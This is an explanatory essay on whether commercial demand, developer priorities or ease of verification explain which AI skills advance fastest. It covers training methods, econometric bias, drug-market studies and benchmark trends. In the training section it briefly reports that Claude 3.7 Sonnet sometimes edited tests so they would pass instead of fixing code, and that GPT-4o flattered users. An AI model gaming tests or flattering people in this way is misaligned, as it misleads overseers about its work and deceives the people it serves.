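# Commercial demand and developer priorities as drivers of which AI capabilities advance

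## The claim that demand decides which AI skills advance

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from an enormous quantity of earlier text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which companies sell for nearly every kind of office work, but the models have improved faster at some kinds than at others. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an international scientific review, lists mathematics, coding and autonomous operation as the areas of fastest improvement. In 2025 the leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and finished some programming jobs that take a person several hours. A model's time horizon is the length of job it can finish at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person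 needs for the job. The same leading systems still failed at some tasks that look simple, and this unevenness is usually called "jagged".

There are two common explanations of why coding and mathematics advanced first. One is that a machine can check the answers, which makes these skills easy to train. The other is that AI companies wanted these skills more than others, because programmers pay for them and because the companies hope to automate their own research, and so put their money and best people there. Both fields are easy to check and companies have worked very hard on both, so the fact that they advanced first supports either explanation equally well. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If progress depends on checkable answers, legal or managerial work may lag for a long time however much companies spend on it, but if progress depends on companies' attention, that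 work lags only until they turn to it.

### How a company trains a model

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they have it predict the next word across a large part of the public internet and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. *2025 LLM Year in Review*, by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025), describes two short stages that followed pretraining at the start of 2025. The model first imitated good example answers, then learned from people's ratings of its own answers. During 2025, the laboratories added a much longer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when an automatic check passes.

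Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, describe the typical set-up for training a model to fix bugs. The model gets a copy of a software project in which some of the tests fail and an instruction to repair the fault, and a grader then runs the tests again. A simulated workplace like this, with its tasks and grader, is called a reinforcement learning environment. The model tries the same task many times, each try gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful tries more likely.

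*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, which compares each attempt with the others in its group. In the simplest version, an attempt counts in the update by its reward minus the group's average reward. If one attempt in eight passes, the average is 0.125, so the success counts for +0.875 and each failure for −0.125. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

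Developers therefore throw away many tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, began one stage with 10,000 tool-use tasks and kept about 2,000 after two filters, one of which removed tasks the model always or never solved. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2 or 3 times in a hundred before they would train on that task. So besides a correct answer key, a field needs a large supply of problems at the right difficulty and a check that is practical to run on every attempt.

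Improving a skill also requires a check that is hard to fool. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check an answer. Reliability can be a problem even in programming, where answers are relatively easy to check. Patel and AJ recount that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes edited the tests so that they would pass instead of fixing the faulty code.

When answers cannot be checked cleanly, developers can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer contains, and have a second model grade against it. OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for health questions. The questions, answers, demonstrations and rubrics that paid specialists write for this purpose are called expert data. Patel and AJ think grading with rubrics opens up many fields, but they also call training in such areas more volatile. They attribute GPT-4o's tendency to flatter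 users partly to OpenAI's training on user preferences.

### Where the companies have to choose

Pretraining on the whole internet improves many skills together, so for some years developers had less to decide about which skills to advance. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), a blog essay, dates this "unintentional" period from 2019 to 2023 and argues that developers have since deliberately picked the skills they want. But some progress during that period may also have been deliberate. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) recalls that chess improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that many people took this for general progress. He attributes the improvement to someone at OpenAI deciding to put a lot of chess data into pretraining.

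Developers who use reinforcement learning have to decide which tasks to build, whom to hire to write them, and which tests the next model should do well on. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general ones. These counts reflect such a decision, though they don't show how much the developer spent on each kind of task. Public tests, or benchmarks, also influence these decisions. In his 2025 review, Karpathy complains that teams inevitably build training environments close to what the benchmarks measure.

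Discussions of "demand" tend to conflate what customers want, what AI companies want and what anyone spends. Commercial demand is what customers will pay for AI that does a given kind of work. The usual measure is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year and so differs from the revenue a company recorded over a year. Developer priorities are what AI companies choose to improve, whether for revenue or for other reasons. For example, a company whose engineers use its product all day, a practice called dogfooding, will learn about the product's failures at coding long before its failures at legal work such as conveyancing. Investment is the money, compute, data and staff time that go into improving AI in one field, whatever the motive.

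Commercial demand and developers' priorities can differ. Olympiad proofs have few paying customers, yet mathematics was among the first fields for which the laboratories built training tasks. Cases where developers neglect skills that are in demand are harder to document. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched the contents of 43 benchmarks for AI agents to the occupations of the US labour market. Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks but accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management work is 88% digital by their estimate and legal work 70%, but these make up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. Wang and colleagues think this is because researchers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify.

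This is only suggestive evidence of demand without investment. Payrolls are a proxy for demand, but a large payroll doesn't mean a customer is ready to buy. Benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for investment because much of what companies train on never becomes public. Still, if value alone determined where developers put their effort, management's share would probably be higher than 1.4%.

### Ease of checking as the explanation

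The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the boldest version of the verifiability account in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By his definition, a task is easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score closely tracks real quality. Ideally, the score also ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei reasons that these conditions let a developer make many updates to the model's weights, each carrying a lot of information.

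Karpathy reached much the same view. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, he called verifiability the most predictive feature of the new kind of programming and asked whether an AI can "practice" a given job. To practice, the model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. This account has since become standard in newspapers. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), in The Irish Times, says that the method works well for mathematics and programming and less well for creative writing or philosophy.

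The account is really about trainability, or how much capability a given investment produces in a field. If a company spends the same budget on bug fixing and on legal drafting, it will make more progress on bug fixing. The bug-fixing team starts from public software projects, whose history often contains the broken version, the repaired version and the tests. It can turn these into thousands of tasks, and a machine grades each attempt in seconds. The legal team has to pay lawyers to invent clients and write rubrics. Two good lawyers may disagree about the same indemnity clause, and the test that matters, whether the clause survives a dispute, may come years later or never. Some of the legal work is easy to check, such as whether a cited case exists, but most of the judgement is hard to check.

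Some skills do seem easier to train than others, but verifiability may not be the only reason. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, coding succeeded because of its abundant data, with 28 million public repositories and more than a billion commits (saved changes), rather than because its problems are tidy. Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that a codebase is already text, so a user can give the model everything it needs to know. Managing a university's finances, by contrast, depends on half-obsolete documents and knowing whom to telephone. She also lists hostile users and physical work among the sources of jaggedness, but not what companies choose to spend on. Data and context are alternatives to verifiability as explanations for why some skills are easier to train. They don't support the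 demand account, since the repositories would be just as full if nobody paid for coding models.

Wei's evidence is weaker than the mechanism he proposes. He observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but also that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have difficulty becoming popular. The sample therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, and every popular benchmark in it attracted people trying to beat it. It is impossible to tell from this sample how fast AI improves at an easily verified task when nobody works on it.

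### Demand and priorities as the explanation

A defender of the demand account can accept the argument about two equal budgets but reply that the budgets were never equal. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* makes this case with the fewest qualifications. It argues that coding agents were the only competent agents of 2025 because the industry had focused on automating engineering and is too small to hold many priorities at once. It says every serious competitor wants to automate one job, AI research, because success there would speed up everything else, while other skills matter mainly for raising capital or earning money. It also predicts a year or two in which public models do much worse than they could at work unrelated to AI research, simply because the best staff are busy elsewhere.

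Customer demand and developer priorities often appear together as explanations for which AI skills advance. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* describes coding tools as a bright spot in the revenue of companies that spend far more than they earn, but suggests that their main motive may be to build coding agents good enough to improve the models themselves. That argument rests more on developer priorities than on customer demand. If it is right, a customer boycott of coding tools would slow the spending without ending it.

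The essay offers reasoning but no spending data. It also concedes that research requires taste and the ability to come up with ideas, and that nobody really knows how to train for these. This counts against a pure version of its thesis, because both are central to the job that every laboratory supposedly wants to automate. The tasks it recommends attacking first, such as turning instructions into code or checking for bugs, are ones for which developers can generate many examples and reward functions. Priority may well explain why the companies tried to automate AI research, but not which parts of it they made progress on first.

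### Companies spend where spending works

In the 2026 conversation, Karpathy ended up attributing jaggedness to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Economically valuable fields, above all code, get more training environments, and he thinks many checkable fields were probably left out of training because the skill was not worth enough. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, the founder of a company that builds environments, said that laboratories look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected office software tasks to boom for that reason.

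This is very likely right as a description of how companies behave, but it makes the two explanations harder to separate, because a company that spends where spending works will invest most in the skills that are easiest to train. Ease of checking may also create demand. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suggest that the first widely used AI products clustered in chat, images and short bits of code because a person can verify those in seconds. They don't measure this, and people can quickly judge some things that are hard to grade automatically, such as whether a picture is ugly. But if they are right, revenue is partly a result of verifiability too. There is also a risk of reverse causality, because a model that codes well attracts programmers, whose payments then look like the reason it codes well.

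Transfer, which is improvement in one field caused by training in another, makes it even harder to tell which spending produced which progress. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes gains in mathematics and general reasoning from reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A field can therefore advance because of money a company spent on another field, so a low budget for a field does not prove that its progress took little money.

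The main difficulty in choosing between the accounts is that verifiability can change. Wei points out that work done in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, can turn a tedious check into a quick one, and Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. Karpathy complains that AI-written code runs but is bloated and brittle, and he suspects that training contains no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. On the verifiability account, this is because elegance is hard to score. Karpathy, however, sees no fundamental obstacle and says that the laboratories just haven't done it yet. Legal drafting, as in the example of the indemnity clause, is likewise hard to train partly because of the nature of law and partly because fewer people have been paid to write the tests.

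## How to separate the effect of investment from the effect of trainability

Companies tend to spend where training works best, so anyone who compares budgets with results across fields will overestimate the effect of spending. Economists faced this problem long before large language models, first with patents and later with new drugs. A simple model shows how large the error can be and what it takes to remove it.

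### Two causes that move together

Suppose that someone can put a single positive number on each field's progress in a year. The model is then:

log progress = log trainability + β × log investment + general progress

General progress is whatever lifts all fields equally, such as faster chips or better pretraining, so it cancels out when fields are compared. β is an elasticity, so 1% more investment produces about β% more progress. If β is 0.5, doubling a field's budget multiplies its progress by about 1.4, and doubling its progress takes four times the budget. Even a small β can matter when budgets are far apart. If β is 0.25, a hundredfold difference in spending makes about a threefold difference in progress.

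Investment has causes of its own. Leaving aside the companies' private motives, let:

log investment = log demand + log trainability

In words, companies spend more where customers pay more and where the companies expect training to work. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, derive a similar relationship for drug research from profit-seeking alone. In their model, new drugs arrive at a rate equal to research productivity times research spending, and firms keep entering until another dollar of research is no longer profitable. Spending on a type of drug then equals the yearly profit from it minus the ratio of the interest rate to research productivity. Spending rises with market size and research productivity, but where both are low enough, nobody invests. That would fit Karpathy's guess about the checkable fields that companies left out of training.

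### The bias in the obvious comparison

The obvious test is to collect budgets and progress for many fields and fit a straight line through the logarithms. The slope of that line is the covariance of log progress and log investment (how far the two move together) divided by the variance of log investment (how widely it differs between fields). Substituting the first equation gives:

estimated slope = β + Cov(log investment, log trainability) / Var(log investment)

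The last term is the bias. It is zero only if budgets are unrelated to trainability, but a sensible company would take trainability into account when setting budgets.

Take a true β of 0.5, and let log demand and log trainability be independent with the same variance, V. Log investment is their sum, so its variance is 2V and its covariance with log trainability is V. The bias is V/2V, or 0.5, and the estimated slope is 1.0, double the truth. Four invented fields reproduce the result:

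| Invented field | Demand | Trainability | Investment | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: many customers, easy to train | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| B: many customers, hard to train | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C: few customers, easy to train | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| D: few customers, hard to train | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A has sixteen times D's budget and makes sixteen times as much progress. The extra money accounts for a fourfold difference, and the rest comes from A being easier to train, so comparing only A and D would overstate the effect of investment. B and C have the same budget, yet C makes four times as much progress.

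Adding trainability to the regression would remove the bias. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, describes a recent case from labour economics in which a similar correction changed the result. Lambert and Schindler related hiring to each occupation's exposure to AI. Occupations exposed to AI also tend to be ones that people can do from home, and when remote work was added to the regression, the AI effect shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. The correction is harder to make for AI companies because it needs a measure of trainability that doesn't depend on how fast the field progressed.

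Estimating the slope also requires a breakdown of research budgets. The handbook chapter *Innovation* points out that even companies that publish their research spending usually give only a total, which reveals little about the kinds of invention they are pursuing. Guessing the breakdown adds random error to the budget figures, which pulls the slope towards zero. If the error has the same variance as true log investment, the estimate in the example drops from 1.0 to 0.5. This matches the true value only because the downward bias from the guesses offsets the upward bias already in the estimate.

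### Demand as an instrument

An instrument is something that changes investment but has no other connection with progress. In the example, demand qualifies. Customers' willingness to pay affects the budget, and by assumption it has nothing to do with how easy the field is to train. The estimate then uses only the part of investment that demand explains:

instrumental estimate = Cov(log progress, log demand) / Cov(log investment, log demand)

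In the table, this means comparing A and B, the fields with many customers, with C and D. By geometric mean, A and B receive four times the investment of C and D and make twice the progress, which gives the correct β of 0.5. The differences in trainability cancel because each pair contains one easy field and one hard one.

Real demand probably doesn't affect progress only through investment. Suppose decades of demand for software produced a large public stock of code that companies can now train on. Demand then also contributes to progress by making coding more trainable, regardless of how much AI companies spend. If 1% more demand makes a field 0.5% more trainable in this way, the instrument gives about 0.83 instead of 0.5, which is not much better than the naive slope. This is a serious problem for coding in particular because there is so much public code.

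If ease of checking itself creates demand, as Catalini and colleagues suggest, a similar problem arises, because trainable fields then have more demand and the pairs no longer balance. Current revenue is an even worse instrument, because a better product attracts more buyers. An economist could avoid this reverse causality by using the wages employers paid in each occupation before large language models existed, since AI's later progress can't have caused them. But programmers' wages in 2015 also paid for some of the code that ended up in public, so those wages could still be linked to AI progress through training data rather than investment.

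### Patents and the pull of demand

The economist Jacob Schmookler also asked whether industrial invention in general follows demand or the state of knowledge. *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (Schmookler, 1962) compared American railway patents with investment in railways over roughly a century. Their long-term rises and falls matched. Patents usually peaked or bottomed out one to three years after investment, though much of that lag was the time the Patent Office took to grant them. To test whether breakthroughs caused these long waves, Schmookler also had an assistant list about 250 important railway inventions. Where the date of a turning point was doubtful, he chose the one that favoured this explanation, but the turning points in important inventions still did not consistently come before those in investment.

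This is decent evidence that knowledge alone did not set the pace of invention, at least once the founding inventions existed. But Schmookler conceded that he couldn't tell whether invention responded to investment or to whatever governed investment, and he had no instrumental variable to separate the two. Rosenberg (1974), in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth*, disputed the other half of the argument, objecting that inventions are not equally possible in all industries. Mowery and Rosenberg, in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, later critically reviewed studies of individual firms that had again found demand to be the dominant influence.

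Schmookler's later work found that patents on capital goods rose about in proportion to the investment of the industries that used them. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test with 15,112 patents from 443 large corporations and found elasticities between 0.44 and 0.69, so demand mattered but with diminishing returns. These results are still correlations between industries and could have the bias shown in the formula.

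*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) divides demand for innovation into a price effect, which steers innovation towards scarce factors of production, and a market size effect, which steers it towards abundant ones. In office work, a few expensive specialists and many lower-paid clerks could therefore attract similar budgets. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) adds that researchers' own tastes can favour one line of work over another. One of its examples is AI, where many researchers most admire systems that match people at a task. On that view, some investment would follow prestige even without customer demand.

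### Two estimates from drug markets

Drug research is a good place to measure the effect of demand, because regulators record each new product and each product has an identifiable group of patients. Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American population as an instrument. Antibiotics sell mostly to the young, and some other drugs to the middle-aged, so as the baby boomers grew older, the markets for different drugs grew and shrank for reasons unrelated to chemistry.

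"Market Size in Innovation" (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) divides drugs into 33 categories and follows approvals from 1970 to 2000. To measure each category's potential market size, it takes spending by age group from surveys in the 1990s, holds that pattern fixed, and calculates how the market would have changed if only the number and incomes of people in each age group had changed. It also compares each category with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between categories in how hard the research is.

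A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The response to the actual market is smaller, because in separate survey data a 1% rise in potential market size went with about 4% more actual use. Dividing the first response by the second, as in the instrumental-variables formula, gives an elasticity of roughly 1, so the number of new drugs rises about in proportion to the actual market.

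The estimate barely changed when Acemoglu and Linn controlled for public research funding. But excluding antibiotics lowered it from 3.8 to 1.7, with a standard error of 2.0, so it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) estimate that a 1% larger market leads to 0.23% more new drugs. At that rate, it takes about $2.5 billion in additional revenue over a drug's life to produce one more new chemical entity (a drug with a new active ingredient). They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007, with population, national income and deaths from the diseases each class of drug treats as instruments for market size. Deaths are a valid instrument only if a new drug doesn't quickly change their number, so the team used broad disease groups and four-year periods, in which an effect on mortality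 is less likely to show.

An elasticity below 1 has several possible causes, and Dubois and colleagues don't choose between them. A bigger market attracts competitors, who push down profit margins. Rival teams may duplicate each other's work, or the easy discoveries may run out. Their estimates range from 0.03 to 0.32 across the versions that assume one elasticity for every disease. The 0.23 figure is an average from a version that lets the elasticity differ by disease.

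Dubois et al. regard Acemoglu and Linn's estimate of 4 for the elasticity of drug innovation to market size as implausible, since it would seem to require innovation to get cheaper as firms do more of it. Comparing it with their own estimate of 0.23 is a little unfair, because the 4 is based on potential market size and the 0.23 on actual revenue. On a like basis the estimates are 1 and 0.23, a gap of about fourfold, which is still too wide to justify using either number for AI.

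### What carries over to AI

The drug studies show that demand can redirect innovation in a field where the science is difficult and uneven, so the demand account of AI progress is at least plausible. But the studies' elasticities measure how innovation responds to market size, not to spending, which is what β measures. If firms raised research budgets by half the percentage that their markets grew, a market elasticity of 0.23 would imply a β of 0.46.

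Comparing a category with itself over time also works less well in AI. The method assumes that research productivity stays constant, or at least doesn't change in step with demand. In AI, a new training method can change the trainability of a whole group of fields within a year, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did in 2025, and companies move their budgets at the same time. Over longer periods, investment itself changes trainability. Acemoglu's 2023 model allows for this through path dependence, in which past advances in a technology make further advances easier. For example, a company that pays lawyers to write thousands of good rubrics makes some progress this year and also makes it cheaper to train models on legal work next year. An estimate from a single year would leave out the second benefit, while in a ten-year comparison that benefit could look like a natural property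 of the field.

Another difficulty is that a count of advances doesn't show how much each one matters. Dubois and colleagues count new drugs, but warn that the count is a poor measure of patients' welfare because the first treatment for a disease may do far more good than the fifth. A count of benchmarks passed has the same problem.

### Shares of progress have no unique answer

People who weigh the two explanations often ask what share of coding's progress came from investment. In this model, that question has several correct answers. Field A's progress is 16 and field D's is 1, a gap of 15 points. If A had D's budget but kept its own trainability, its progress would fall to 4, so the budget seems to account for 12 of the 15 points, or 80%. But if A had D's trainability and kept its own budget, its progress would also fall to 4, so trainability accounts for 80% too.

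Raising only D's budget to A's level lifts progress from 1 to 4, which is 3 points, or 20% of the gap. The shares don't sum to 100% because the causes multiply. Most of the gap appears only when both are present, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

Logarithms turn the multiplied effects of budget and trainability into a sum, but each one's share still depends on whether we credit trainability for the spending it attracted. A is four doublings ahead of D, two from its budget and two from its trainability, so each directly accounts for half of the lead. However, one of the budget doublings came about because companies expected training to work for A. If that doubling counts as an effect of trainability, demand is responsible for only one doubling in four, or 25%.

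Statistics on "variance explained" have the same weakness. When Scherer related companies' patents to their sales in each industry, sales alone explained 24% of the variation. After he sorted the industries into seven groups by the richness of their technology, the figure rose to 81%. In logarithms, the same step raised it from 35% to 65%, so the apparent importance of technology depends on the scale. The elasticity of patents with respect to sales fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. Technology explained much of the difference between industries, but leaving it out caused almost no bias in the elasticity because sales had little to do with the technology groups. There is no reason to expect this to hold for AI, because companies consider trainability when they set budgets.

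Questions about a specific change have definite answers. Doubling field B's budget would have raised its progress from 2 to about 2.8. Giving B the whole of A's budget would have raised it to 4, still a quarter of what A achieved. Whether law would have kept up with coding, given the same money, is a question of this kind. Answering it requires knowing β and the difference in trainability between the two fields, but it doesn't require dividing credit between investment and trainability.

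### Designs that could supply the answer

A few kinds of comparison can help estimate these numbers without an ideal instrument. The simplest uses fields where demand and trainability differ, like B and C. Slow progress despite high demand and heavy spending would point to trainability. Fast progress with few customers would too, but only if companies hadn't spent heavily for reasons of their own, which makes mathematics hard to interpret. These comparisons therefore need evidence on spending as well as revenue. Researchers also need to judge trainability in advance, because it is circular to call a field trainable because it advanced. Scherer guarded against this by sorting his industries before he ran any regressions.

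A sudden change in spending gives better evidence, provided that something other than a technical breakthrough caused it. Medicare Part D, a subsidised drug programme for elderly and disabled Americans, brought such a change. Healthcare Economist (2017) quotes a study that found a break in the trend of drug trials after the programme passed, with larger percentage increases in the drug classes that its members used most. The difference between classes matters because there is no reason to expect a general boom in drug research to favour the ones members used most. Applying this design to AI requires a spending change with a known date, measurements from well before that date, and similar fields in which the companies did not increase spending. If companies invested in finance because a new grading method had just made financial work trainable, the comparison would wrongly attribute the method's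 effect to the investment.

The outcome measured has to be progress rather than activity. Dubois and colleagues report that in the Medicare study, a 1% larger market led to 2.8% more early-stage trials, but they caution that a smaller proportion of those trials may lead to useful drugs. Similarly, a jump in the number of training tasks that AI companies buy is only a sign of effort.

A company can estimate the effect of investment within one field by varying the number of training tasks. If it trains copies of a model on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 legal tasks, and progress doubles at each step, β is 0.5 for that field over that range. Trainability hardly affects the estimate, because the field is the same throughout. The tasks must be of the same quality in every training set, and the test must differ from the training material. The result may not hold in other fields. Dubois and colleagues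 found that elasticities varied from one class of drug to another, and there is no obvious reason why law and accounting should share a single β.

Comparing companies is another way to hold the field constant. Suppose one company concentrates on coding while a rival divides its money evenly between coding and law. Subtracting the first company's lead in law from its lead in coding gives an estimate of the effect of investment. This removes the effects of each field's trainability, which both companies face, and of each company's general strength. The method requires knowing roughly how much each company spent on each field. It fails if a company specialises where it already has unusual talent, or if rivals copy each other's results quickly enough to erase the difference.

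All of these comparisons go wrong if training a model in one field improves its performance in another. Acemoglu and Linn mention Viagra, which came out of research on high blood pressure and angina, but Dubois and colleagues believe such crossovers between broad classes of drugs are fairly rare. They may be common in language models. If coding practice improves legal reasoning, an observer will overestimate the trainability of law and underestimate the effect of investment in coding. To measure transfer, a developer has to train otherwise identical models on one field each and test every model on all the other fields.

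## Measuring which capabilities advanced fastest

Comparing investment with progress requires a measure of progress that means the same thing in every field, and test scores don't provide one. In autumn 2025, the best model solved about 81% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing. The best agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Programming was probably ahead, but the percentages can't show by how much, because each depends on how hard its test is.

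### Why percentages can't be compared

The formula behind METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes the problem easy to see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relates a model's success at a task to the time a skilled person needs for it:

log-odds of success = s × log₂(time horizon / task length)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When a task is as long as the time horizon, the logarithm is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The slope s averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.8.

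Suppose a model's time horizon grows from 15 minutes to four hours. On a test of one-hour tasks, its score rises from 23% to 77%. On a test of 32-hour tasks, the same improvement raises its score from 1.5% to 14%. Someone who saw only the scores would think the model had improved much more in one field than in the other.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same size. A test can rank two models, but the distance between their scores doesn't show how much better one is.

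Measures based on human performance or judgment are easier to compare across fields. A time horizon converts scores into hours of skilled human work. Other tests measure whether a client would accept the model's work, or whether experts prefer it to a professional's. The standard still varies somewhat between fields, since a client may be stricter about a logo than a spreadsheet, but it doesn't depend entirely on which questions the test includes.

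### Time horizons across fields

METR selected nine existing tests that had some estimate of human completion times and public scores for many models. Where results were available by task or difficulty level, it estimated both the horizon and the slope. Where a test had only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon from the score. On its own software tasks, this shortcut usually gave estimates within 25% of the full method's.

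| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |

Computer use was behind but improved at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or just under two years of progress at four months per doubling. If computer use and the field ahead of it both keep doubling at that speed, computer use will stay just under two years behind. Self-driving improved more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year compared with three for a field that doubles every four months, so the gap between them grows about fivefold every year.

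The distinction between a field's level and its yearly improvement matters for explaining uneven progress, because investment and trainability are supposed to determine the improvement. Computer use did not improve slowly, but its level was low. METR suggests that clumsy tools may explain the low level, since OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failures on that test to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

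Estimates of how fast capabilities advance also seem more robust than estimates of their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's software data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, though this is still small compared with a fortyfold gap.

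Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use has a similar range where difficulty barely rises, computer-use models were just entering it in early 2025, and their fast doubling may overstate their improvement.

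### The newest measurements

METR's software tasks have since become too easy for the best models. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the data were sparse earlier too, with only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range where the best models made their progress in 2025.

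METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

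The models did worse at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to AI research, which is the job the leading companies most want to automate. A lack of interest in AI research as a whole therefore can't easily explain the weakness, though the companies may have trained their models much less on judgement than on code.

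### SWE-bench, from 2% to saturation

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023 with 2,294 problems from public software projects. A model receives a project and a description of a bug, and writes a fix. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Work Agents* that the grader then runs tests on the modified project, whereas some benchmarks of office work have a second model grade the results against a checklist.

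Claude 2, the best model when SWE-bench was released, solved 1.96% of its problems. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had checked for fairness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of these that October, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% in November 2025. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, because faulty tests accounted for many of the remaining failures and models had been trained on some of the solutions. The benchmark, which models could barely solve at first, had become nearly useless in a little over two years, and the same later happened even faster to the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

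Part of this rise came from changes to the test and the tools. The 500 checked problems were fairer than the full set, and the later models could explore a project and run code, while Claude 2 had one attempt with a few files. OpenAI also estimated that an engineer would need less than an hour for about nine in ten of the problems, so a model with a time horizon of several hours should solve most of them. The rise still reflects real progress in coding, but it doesn't show how far coding was ahead of other fields.

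Epoch AI found signs that progress had sped up in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that companies had deliberately targeted these areas, where answers are easy to check, so progress in other areas may not have sped up in the same way. Progress didn't speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies hadn't focused their training on that set-up, but there was also too little early data to be sure of detecting a change.

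### Tests of broader work

OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed them. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

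*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published a month after GDPval, found much weaker AI performance. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought samples of past work from freelancers, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The 240 projects range from architecture and product design to video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and they agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

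The models behind these two results were only weeks apart, and both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work. Much of the difference in results comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks supply the relevant material and require one well-defined product, usually a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. A Remote Labor Index project may require a working game or a consistent set of architectural drawings, and one broken file can make the whole project fail. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for each project but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

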